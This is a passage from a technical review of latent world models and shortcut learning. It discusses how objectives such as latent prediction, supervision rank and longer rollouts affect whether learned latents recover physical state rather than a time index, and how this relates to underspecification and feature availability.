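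Udrescu and Tegmark took the remedy from knot theory, which shows that a d-dimensional surface cannot be knotted in n dimensions if n > 3(1 + d)/2. For a two-dimensional sheet, five dimensions are enough. They trained with five latent dimensions, then reduced these to two using principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance. Those two directions accounted for over 90% of the variance, so the sheet had become nearly flat.

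The researchers tested five kinds of motion, each with 100–150 videos of about 30 frames. The latent spaces from the five experiments were the same up to affine maps. An automated formula search then recovered the equations of motion that generated the videos, apart from a small error in one coefficient. The method also recovered undistorted coordinates from severely warped video. The recovered equations are stronger evidence of the intended structure than a probe could give, because they came from the latents' own motion. But four of the five systems have linear dynamics, which L_nl favours.

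These penalties would not exclude a time index. The latent (q₀, v₀, t) changes at a constant rate, so L_nl and L_acc are both zero. The spring's true position accelerates, so it has a higher L_acc. In this experiment, the encoder reads one frame at a time, which rules out the time index. The rocket starts at random positions and velocities, so the same frame occurs at different times in different videos, and the encoder cannot infer t from it.

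### Keeping nearby frames close together

Another approach shapes the latent space using only temporal information, without assumptions about the equations of motion. *Cloning Deterministic Worlds* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on first-person video from mazes and a Minecraft map whose layouts never changed. A model that received the agent's true position and heading kept its error near zero over long rollouts, while a standard autoencoder with the same architecture accumulated error quickly. The autoencoder's rollouts tended to jump between distant places with similar-looking walls, probably because training for reconstruction had given those places similar latents.

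Xia and colleagues added two terms to the autoencoder's loss. The slowness term is the average distance between the latents of all frames in a short stretch of video. The uniformity term pushes latents from different videos apart:

L_uniform = log E[exp(−2‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖²)]

Here pᵢ and pⱼ are latents from different videos, each passed through a linear layer and then scaled to length 1. The representations collapsed with the slowness term alone.

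The standard autoencoder had a lower reconstruction error than the new model (0.00039 against 0.00061), but a probe for position and heading had a larger error on its latents (0.136 against 0.058). The main results give the baseline's probe error in the larger maze as 0.106, which is still higher than the new model's. Reconstruction error alone would therefore lead someone to choose the model whose latents gave a less accurate estimate of the agent's location. The new model's rollouts were also more accurate with all three types of latent dynamics that Xia and colleagues tried, though still much less accurate than those of the model with the true state.

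Neither term describes the structure of a maze. The uniformity term separates latents from different videos even when the agent is in the same place, which works against giving equal states equal latents. The slowness term would be lowest for a latent that stays constant throughout a video, but reconstruction prevents this because the decoder has to draw the current frame from the current latent. The linear layer also helps by letting the latent keep details that the two terms would otherwise remove. Without this layer, the probe did slightly better (0.054), but reconstruction error rose to 0.00291.

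Comparing reconstruction errors can't separate how much information a latent contains from how that information is arranged. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* therefore trained each autoencoder on robot videos until it reached the same reconstruction error, then trained a world model on its latents. Adding latent prediction to the autoencoder's loss reduced the world model's squared pixel error by 3.0% on familiar robot setups, 14.0% on new ones and 9.7% at the end of long rollouts. Predicting future pixels instead of future latents barely helped.

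The gains required much more training. With latent prediction, the autoencoder needed 156,500 updates to reach the target, about 35 times the 4,400 needed for reconstruction alone. A contrastive objective, which trains the model to pick out the true next latent from among others, took about 22 times as many updates as reconstruction alone. Giving the decoder a past frame as well as the latent removed much of the conflict between reconstruction and latent prediction. With equal training and a suitable weight on latent prediction, this version matched the ordinary autoencoder's reconstruction error, while a linear predictor left about half as much of the latent variance unexplained.

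However, the past frame also makes reconstruction a weaker test of the latent. A decoder can get the background from an earlier frame, so the latent doesn't need to contain it, and the decoders relied more on the past frame as the weight on prediction increased. The robot experiments measured rollouts and agreement with real robot trials, not whether the latents held the robot's state. Their results support using predictable latents to improve rollouts, but are only indirect evidence about the intended structure.

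### One variable for each independent target

What a model has to predict also affects what its latent contains. Vakalis distinguishes between whether a training signal could identify a variable and whether the trained latent encodes it. To test this, Vakalis trained a DreamerV3-style model on images built from four slowly changing variables and a much more conspicuous distractor. A linear map could recover the four variables from the images with an R² of about 0.85, so the information was available.

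When the model also had to predict one combination of the four variables as a reward, a probe for those variables on the latent reached an average R² of only 0.10. When the model had to predict all four, R² rose to 0.765. The two models also had different kinds of prediction head, so Vakalis ran a series of experiments that varied only the number of independent combinations. The latent encoded as many variables as there were combinations, from one to four. Giving more weight to a single combination did not make the latent encode a second variable.

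Vakalis calls the number of independent targets the supervision rank. For variables L with covariance Σ and targets Y = UᵀL, it is the rank of UᵀΣU. Using the same target twice leaves the rank at one. Adding independent targets is similar to adding independent value functions in value equivalence, where each one rules out more models. Supervision rank matters only for variables the model doesn't already learn from the rest of training. In an environment where each frame showed all four variables clearly, the model learned all of them from reconstruction alone, and extra targets added nothing.

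A model can also fail to learn a variable that is present in the training data because the variable has too little effect on the loss. In another environment, a hidden coefficient determined how strongly each value of a signal depended on the previous one. The coefficient could not be read from a single frame, but a simple statistic of successive frames recovered it with R² = 0.81. Vakalis's probes did not find it in models trained to predict the next observation. Using it would have reduced their loss by only about 0.3%. With an extra head to predict the coefficient, one training run recovered it with R² = 0.78. Another run memorised the training episodes instead, until Vakalis raised the weight of the new target tenfold.

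The size of the possible reduction in loss doesn't always predict which solution a training run will reach. Vakalis made a variable available both in single frames and through a relationship over time, then arranged the data so that losing the temporal information would raise the loss more. The models still took the variable from single frames. They were able to use the temporal information, because when Vakalis removed the single-frame source, a probe recovered the variable with an R² of 0.90. In a setting close to the probe's threshold, nine of twenty otherwise identical runs learned to use the temporal information.

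### Mass, drag and stiffness

*What Can Latent World Models Know?* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines the same question for physical properties. In its simulated environment, PokeWorld, a robot finger pushes a disc whose mass, drag and stiffness differ between episodes but never affect its appearance. Mass determines how much a push changes the disc's velocity. Drag determines how quickly a gliding disc slows down. Stiffness mainly affects the brief peak in force when the finger hits the disc and hardly changes the disc's motion.

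The JEPA world models differed in which sensors they received and which they were trained to predict. The table gives the R² of a linear probe during contact.

| Inputs | Targets besides future latents | Mass | Drag | Stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | None | 0.13 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Video, finger motion, touch | None | 0.21 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Video | Touch | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Video, finger motion, touch | Finger motion, touch | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.50 |

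Stiffness could be read from the latents when the model had to predict touch, even if it only saw video. Receiving touch as input was not enough. The best prediction of a future observation depends on stiffness only if stiffness changes that observation, and stiffness changes the force peak a great deal but barely changes the next images. For comparison, a network that Tan and colleagues trained directly on all the sensor data recovered stiffness with an R² of 0.78 and drag with 0.41, so the latents made only part of the available information easy to read.

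The same pattern appeared in recordings of a real robot. Force was one of the inputs, so a linear probe could recover the current force even from an untrained network, with an R² of 0.91. After the network was trained to predict only future latents, R² fell to −0.16. When it was also trained to predict the robot's pose and force, R² was 0.88.

Predicting further ahead helps for a similar reason. On the spring, an error of 0.1 in the initial velocity shifts the position by only 0.0125 after one step, but by 0.09 after sixteen. In PokeWorld, adding predictions four and sixteen steps ahead to the next-step prediction raised the R² for the disc's position from 0.05 to 0.90 and for its velocity from 0.11 to 0.35. With a weaker SIGReg penalty, the R² for position was already 0.85 with next-step prediction alone, but the longer horizons still raised the R² for velocity from 0.30 to 0.64.

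Probe accuracy can be a poor guide to whether a model predicts a variable's effects correctly. The models' predicted glide distances for a disc fell with drag at almost exactly the true rate, although the probe recovered drag poorly during contact. Tan and colleagues then trained a model with extra targets from which drag, mass and stiffness were easy to compute. A probe read drag from this model almost perfectly while the disc was gliding, yet the model predicted that discs with more drag would glide farther. Adding targets that reveal a variable can evidently put it in the latent without making the latent dynamics predict its effects correctly.

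### Latent dynamics as a differential equation

*world2vec* changes the latent dynamics instead. Its network outputs a rate of change for the latent, and each step adds this rate times the length of the step:

zₜ₊₁ = zₜ + Δt · f(zₜ, aₜ)

The model reads three frames at a time and trains on rollouts of 10 to 40 steps. Training compares each predicted latent with the one the encoder infers from the actual frames, and uses SIGReg or a contrastive loss to prevent collapse.

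Latent rollout consistency after one second averaged 96–98% across Pendulum, Reacher and CartPole, compared with 37–51% for similar models with one-step training and ordinary next-latent prediction. Without any reward in training, a planner using the contrastive version scored 826 out of 1,000 on Pendulum and 895 on Reacher. It scored only 232 on CartPole, where agents trained on reward reached about 900.

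The longer training rollouts seem to matter more than the differential equation. With the equation in place, lengthening the rollouts from one step to twenty raised the SIGReg version's consistency from 59% to 90% on Pendulum and from 0% to 86% on CartPole. The equation's benefit depended on the latent's size. With the contrastive loss and 32 latent dimensions, the equation raised consistency from 51% to 94% and the R² of a nonlinear probe for the state from 0.39 to 0.93. When the latent had only as many dimensions as the physical state, ordinary prediction was already about as consistent, at 95%.

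The CartPole results also show that making a latent more predictable does not necessarily make the state of the cart and pole easier to recover from it. As the training rollouts grew from 1 to 40 steps, the SIGReg version's consistency rose from 0% to 89%, but the probe's R² for the state stayed between 0.38 and 0.39.

Further experiments scrambled the physical states of 71 chaotic systems with a fixed nonlinear function. Adding noise to the motion helped an affine map recover the states, raising the median R² from about 0.8 without noise to 0.98 at the highest noise level. Without noise, a system may never move in some directions of its state space, so the data can't determine the latent along those directions. The Gaussian theorem also relies on noise in every variable, but a researcher with recordings of an existing system usually can't add noise to its motion.

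A differential equation also requires latents that change smoothly, which an ordinary image encoder may not provide. In *Continuity-Preserving Convolutional Autoencoders for Learning Continuous Latent Dynamical Models from Images*, Zhu, Pan and Li (2025) consider a narrow bar that slides steadily across an image. A small convolutional filter responds while the bar is under it and stops when the bar leaves, so its output jumps although the motion is smooth. They prove that the latents evolve continuously if the filters vary smoothly from pixel to pixel, and they add a penalty that encourages this. The time-index latent is also smooth, so neither this penalty nor the differential equation would exclude it.

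### Which of these would exclude a time index

Recordings need to start from different states for a model to recover the intended structure, but this is not sufficient. If they all started from the same state, elapsed time would be a function of the state until the motion repeated, and the two could not be told apart from the data. Varied starts rule out a model that only tracks elapsed time, but not one that also stores the initial position q₀ and velocity v₀.

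A limited decoder can exclude the time index completely. For example, if the decoder can only draw a circle at a fixed weighted sum of the latent numbers, it cannot reproduce the frames from two constants and a counter, because no weighted sum of them oscillates. But this decoder would also reject phase and energy, which are legitimate coordinates, and it could not draw a complex scene such as a kitchen. A less restrictive option is to train on longer rollouts, which make the task harder only for the time-index decoder. Over 1,000 steps of 0.125, that decoder would have to reproduce about 20 oscillations.

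Random pushes remove the time index's main advantage, which is that its dynamics are trivial. The latent dynamics would have to revise q₀ and v₀ after each push, which is harder than updating position and momentum directly. A penalty on complicated dynamics would then favour the intended solution.

A short encoder window does not prevent the shortcut if the encoder runs only once. A Hamiltonian model that encodes the first five frames can still output the starting state and use its latent dynamics to count time steps from there. The window helps when the model encodes every part of the recording and training compares these latents with the rollout, as in Udrescu and Tegmark's method and *world2vec*.

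Together with reconstruction, this comparison is enough to exclude the time index on an undisturbed spring. Suppose that the encoder reads a short window, the latent dynamics predicts every encoded latent exactly, and the decoder reproduces every frame from its latent. Because the window is short, moments with the same state have the same latent. Moments with the same latent also have the same predicted latents and therefore the same future frames, which on the spring means they have the same state. The latent is therefore an invertible relabelling of the state. This result is weaker than the linear recovery in the Gaussian theorem, but it holds without assumptions about distributions and for any number of latent dimensions.

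The argument has two gaps in practice. First, if someone pushes the mass, it can reach the same state after different recent frames, so the encoder could give that state more than one latent. Second, the argument requires the losses to be exactly zero, and a model with near-zero losses can still omit a small object, like the white circle on the grey background.

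## How these failures compare with shortcut learning, overfitting and underspecification

Most research on shortcuts concerns classifiers, networks that assign inputs to categories. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under different conditions. As an example, they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the objects appeared elsewhere, it did no better than guessing, so it had learned their locations instead of their shapes.

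An overfitted rule gives correct answers on the training data but not on new data of the same kind, whereas a shortcut fails only when the kind of data changes. The star and moon pictures give no reason to classify by shape rather than location. Counting white pixels would also have worked, since the moons were smaller.

Underspecification describes a training procedure rather than a single solution. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind. This matters when those models behave differently elsewhere. One of their examples is a standard epidemic model, in which β is the rate of transmission and D is how long an infection lasts on average. Early in an epidemic almost everyone is susceptible,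 so the number of infected people I follows

dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) I

Early case counts therefore determine β − 1/D, but not β or D separately. For example, β = 0.3 per day with D = 10 days gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does β = 0.7 with D = 2. Both fit the early data, but the first predicts that 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second about 5%. In simulations by D'Amour and colleagues, the forecast depended on the value of D at which training happened to start.

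D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with structural failures, in which the most accurate model has to use the wrong feature. For example, one skin-cancer classifier relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected the doctors' judgement, so ignoring them would have made the classifier less accurate. In an underspecified problem, a good model can be as accurate as the bad ones, but training doesn't favour it over them. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genes, each using different representatives of groups of near-duplicate genetic variants. The models did about equally well on British test data, but their performance varied much more on people from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between the models' scores on the two groups was only 0.135.

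### Where the time-index solution belongs

Training on reconstruction alone is underspecified for the mass on a spring, because the time-index solution and the intended one can reach the same loss. Learning the time-index solution isn't a structural failure, since the intended solution predicts just as well. It isn't overfitting either, because the encoder can infer q₀ and v₀ from new recordings. Whether it is a shortcut as Geirhos and colleagues define the term depends on the decoder.

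| Solution | New data of the same kind | Changed data | Same latent for the same state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A label for each training video, plus a counter | Fails | Fails | No |
| Classifying stars and moons by location | Passes | Fails when the objects move | Not applicable |
| Time index, decoder accurate only at trained times | Passes | Fails on longer videos | No |
| Time index, ideal decoder | Passes | Passes on longer videos | No |
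| Position and momentum | Passes | Passes on longer videos | Yes |

Moving a star reveals the location rule because location and shape then predict different answers. No video of an undisturbed spring can distinguish an ideal time-index model from one with the intended latent structure. An unexpected push doesn't distinguish them either. Neither model receives information about the push during a rollout, so both continue the old motion. If the encoder runs again after the push, both predict the new motion correctly. A stiffer spring would cause the same errors in both models.

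Editing the latent can separate them. Suppose that adding 0.1 to one latent number at the start of a rollout acts like a small push, raising the momentum by 0.1. If the latent holds position and momentum, the same edit has the same effect at any later time. In the time-index latent, the number is v₀, and adding Δ to it at time t changes the decoded state by

Δ sin t in position and Δ cos t in momentum

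The edit moves the mass by 0.1 and leaves its momentum unchanged when it is applied a quarter of an oscillation into the recording. In a latent that holds phase and energy, the effect of an edit also varies, but only with the current state. A fair test would therefore apply the edit in recordings that reach the same state after different lengths of time. If the latent holds phase and energy, the effect should be the same in each.

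### Why networks prefer some features to others

When several solutions fit the data, the network's tendencies help determine which one it learns. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the correct label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They built datasets with a core feature that gave the right label 90% of the time and a less reliable shortcut feature, then made the shortcut more available by amplifying its signal. With enough amplification, networks relied on the shortcut more than an optimal classifier would, and sometimes more than on the core feature. This bias grew with network depth, and linear networks showed little of it.

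They also derived a rule for wide networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Such a network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product aμ, where a is the feature's amplification and μ increases with its predictivity. A feature that is 90% accurate has μ = 1.28, and one that is 85% accurate has μ = 1.04. By this rule, the network is more sensitive to the less predictive feature once that feature's amplification is more than about 1.24 times the other's. The derivation depends on several approximations, so the exact ratio probably won't hold in practical networks.

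In images, a feature's availability can depend simply on its size. Hermann and colleagues trained a standard image classifier on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the label. When the circle was larger, the classifier relied more on the circle's colour, even when that colour predicted the label less reliably than the square's. Shrinking the background in photographs of birds, or removing its colour, made classifiers rely more on the bird.

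*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) finds that networks first learn the features with the greatest variance in the raw data. In its dataset of coloured digits, colour alone accounted for 25% of the variance. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that networks used a few coarse image patterns even though finer patterns predicted the label better. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) shows that shortcut features can still dominate when the margin between classes is controlled, which suggests that the common explanation, that training favours wide margins, is incomplete.

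The preference also depends on the network. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) used labels that depend on whether a hidden subset of bits contains an odd number of ones, a feature that becomes less available as the string gets longer. Transformers performed better with noisy labels, while plain fully connected networks were better at learning long strings. But the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings, so architecture may not explain the whole difference.

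Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict when more data will move a network off a shortcut. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the data, whose expected length, apart from a constant, is

L + N × D

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the model, N is the number of examples and D is the number of bits lost per example through imperfect prediction. If the intended rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut but saves 0.1 bits per example, it becomes the better choice after 10,000 examples. Their networks changed features in the predicted order on a version of the coloured digits task. The theory also predicts that more data can do harm, by making it worthwhile to learn complicated cues that hold only in the training environments.

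An ideal time-index model has the same D as the intended solution. More recordings of the same length would therefore never favour the intended solution, and the model with the shorter description would be preferred at every N. Longer recordings could change this by making the time-index decoder more complicated.

### Finding frames that are out of order

In self-supervised learning, the training targets come from the data instead of human labels. Dave, Jenni and Shah (*No More Shortcuts*, 2023) trained video models to find out-of-order frames and to identify which of three playback speeds was used between each pair of frames. These tasks should teach a model how people and objects move. To check this, the researchers trained some models on patches of 32 by 32 pixels, about 2% of the area of a full frame.

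| Input | Finding displaced frames (mean average precision) | Identifying speed (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Full frames | 87.6% | 57.9% |
| Patches | 78.2% | 52.3% |
| Full frames, each cropped differently | 84.1% | 56.8% |
| Patches, each frame cropped differently | 26.1% | 33.1% |

A small patch was nearly enough because it changes little between neighbouring frames, so a displaced frame stands out. Cropping and resizing each frame separately remedied this, because the same patch no longer showed the same part of the scene. Models that saw only the patch then fell roughly to chance, which is 33% for three speeds and about 25% for displaced frames, while models that saw full frames lost little accuracy.

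The patch models, like the Sonic agent that saw only the scoreboard, show that a cue was sufficient, but not how much the full models relied on it. Dave and colleagues also found that the learned features worked considerably better on other video tasks with separate cropping, which suggests that the full models had been using the shortcut too.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Models that produce the same output can also differ greatly in their internal organisation when there is no hidden physical state to recover. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares small networks that take a pixel's coordinates and output its colour. Running such a network on every pixel draws a picture. Each neuron's responses across the pixels also form a picture, so researchers can see the whole computation.

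One of the networks, which drew a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where users bred pictures by choosing their favourites while an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks that generated them. Kumar and colleagues converted it into a standard layered network, replaced its weights with random ones and trained it by gradient descent, the usual method, to draw the same skull. The retrained network's picture was practically identical to the original.

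Left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers of the evolved network and persisted, but in the trained network it appeared only at the output. Changing a single weight in the evolved network could widen the mouth or close one eye, whereas in the trained network it only distorted the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, because it computes the two sides separately, and entangled, because parts that should be independent affect each other. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) interprets the two networks as having representations that match on all observations but differ under intervention. The same is true of the time-index latent and the true state.

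Kumar and colleagues still found disorder in the trained network when they looked for order in other coordinate systems, where meaningful features might be spread over several neurons. They searched using principal component analysis and by changing weights in random directions. They also found disorder in networks with ordinary ReLU units, so the unusual activation functions of the evolved network don't explain it.

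The comparison is harder to defend because a single picture contains no information about how skulls vary, so nothing in the training data favoured weights that open the mouth. The evolved network descended from many pictures that people had selected, and these became symmetrical long before they looked like a skull. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that this is a toy domain and that they don't know how much the order of discovery, the gradual growth of the network or the lack of a fixed goal contributed. They suggest training on many skulls as a further experiment. Their evidence from language models is weaker. GPT-3 added up office supplies correctly and animals incorrectly, but in only three trials each, and GPT-4 no longer made this mistake.

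Later experiments suggest that gradient descent doesn't have to produce such disorder. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the evolved network's sparse wiring, retrained the other weights and got partly symmetric features. They also removed neurons that nearly duplicated others, which cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its features more regular. Three other pruning methods scored zero on their test, in which a vision-language model judges whether the picture still shows the same object after a weight changes. The results depended strongly on the network's depth.

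In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), a group that includes two of Kumar's co-authors, added a second network to compress the first one's internal activity, and penalised the first network when this compression failed. Networks trained this way to draw a butterfly had much more regular internal features. On division modulo 97, the median run of a transformer trained this way generalised to unseen problems in about one-twelfth as many steps as with weight decay (a standard penalty on large weights) alone. Regular features therefore probably don't require evolution guided by people. Sheppard and colleagues also cite Nick Cammarata's 2026 argument that networks are easier to understand than researchers had thought, but they point out that being able to describe a representation doesn't make it good.

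### Testable predictions and where they fail

More data of the same kind should remove a shortcut only if the shortcut predicts that data less well than the intended solution does. This assumes that training can find the intended solution. Paren found that, with a fixed number of training steps, more distinct examples could slow transformers' learning so much that their final accuracy fell.

If training is underspecified, models that differ only in their random starting weights should have similar test errors but different results under new conditions. D'Amour and colleagues use this as a practical check. The check can miss a shortcut that every run learns, which could easily happen with the stars and moons.

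If availability works in world models as it does in classifiers, enlarging or brightening a neglected object should make the latent more likely to encode it. This prediction could fail for a JEPA because the slow-feature shortcut favours whatever stays constant, so the latent could still encode a small static object instead of a large moving one.

A flexible component downstream of the latent can model the motion that the latent dynamics was meant to model. To test this, researchers could remove the latent dynamics and train a decoder on only the encoded opening frames and the time. If this decoder predicted later frames as accurately as the full model, low pixel error would not be evidence that the full model's latent dynamics had learned the motion. As with the patch models, this result would show only that the shortcut was possible.

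A component separate from the latent may also supply the information the latent was meant to hold. Vakalis used a model with both a recurrent memory and a separate latent. When the prediction head could read both, it could get the required variables from the memory while the latent held an irrelevant distractor. To prevent this, Vakalis let the head read only the latent. Restricting the decoder would not have worked.
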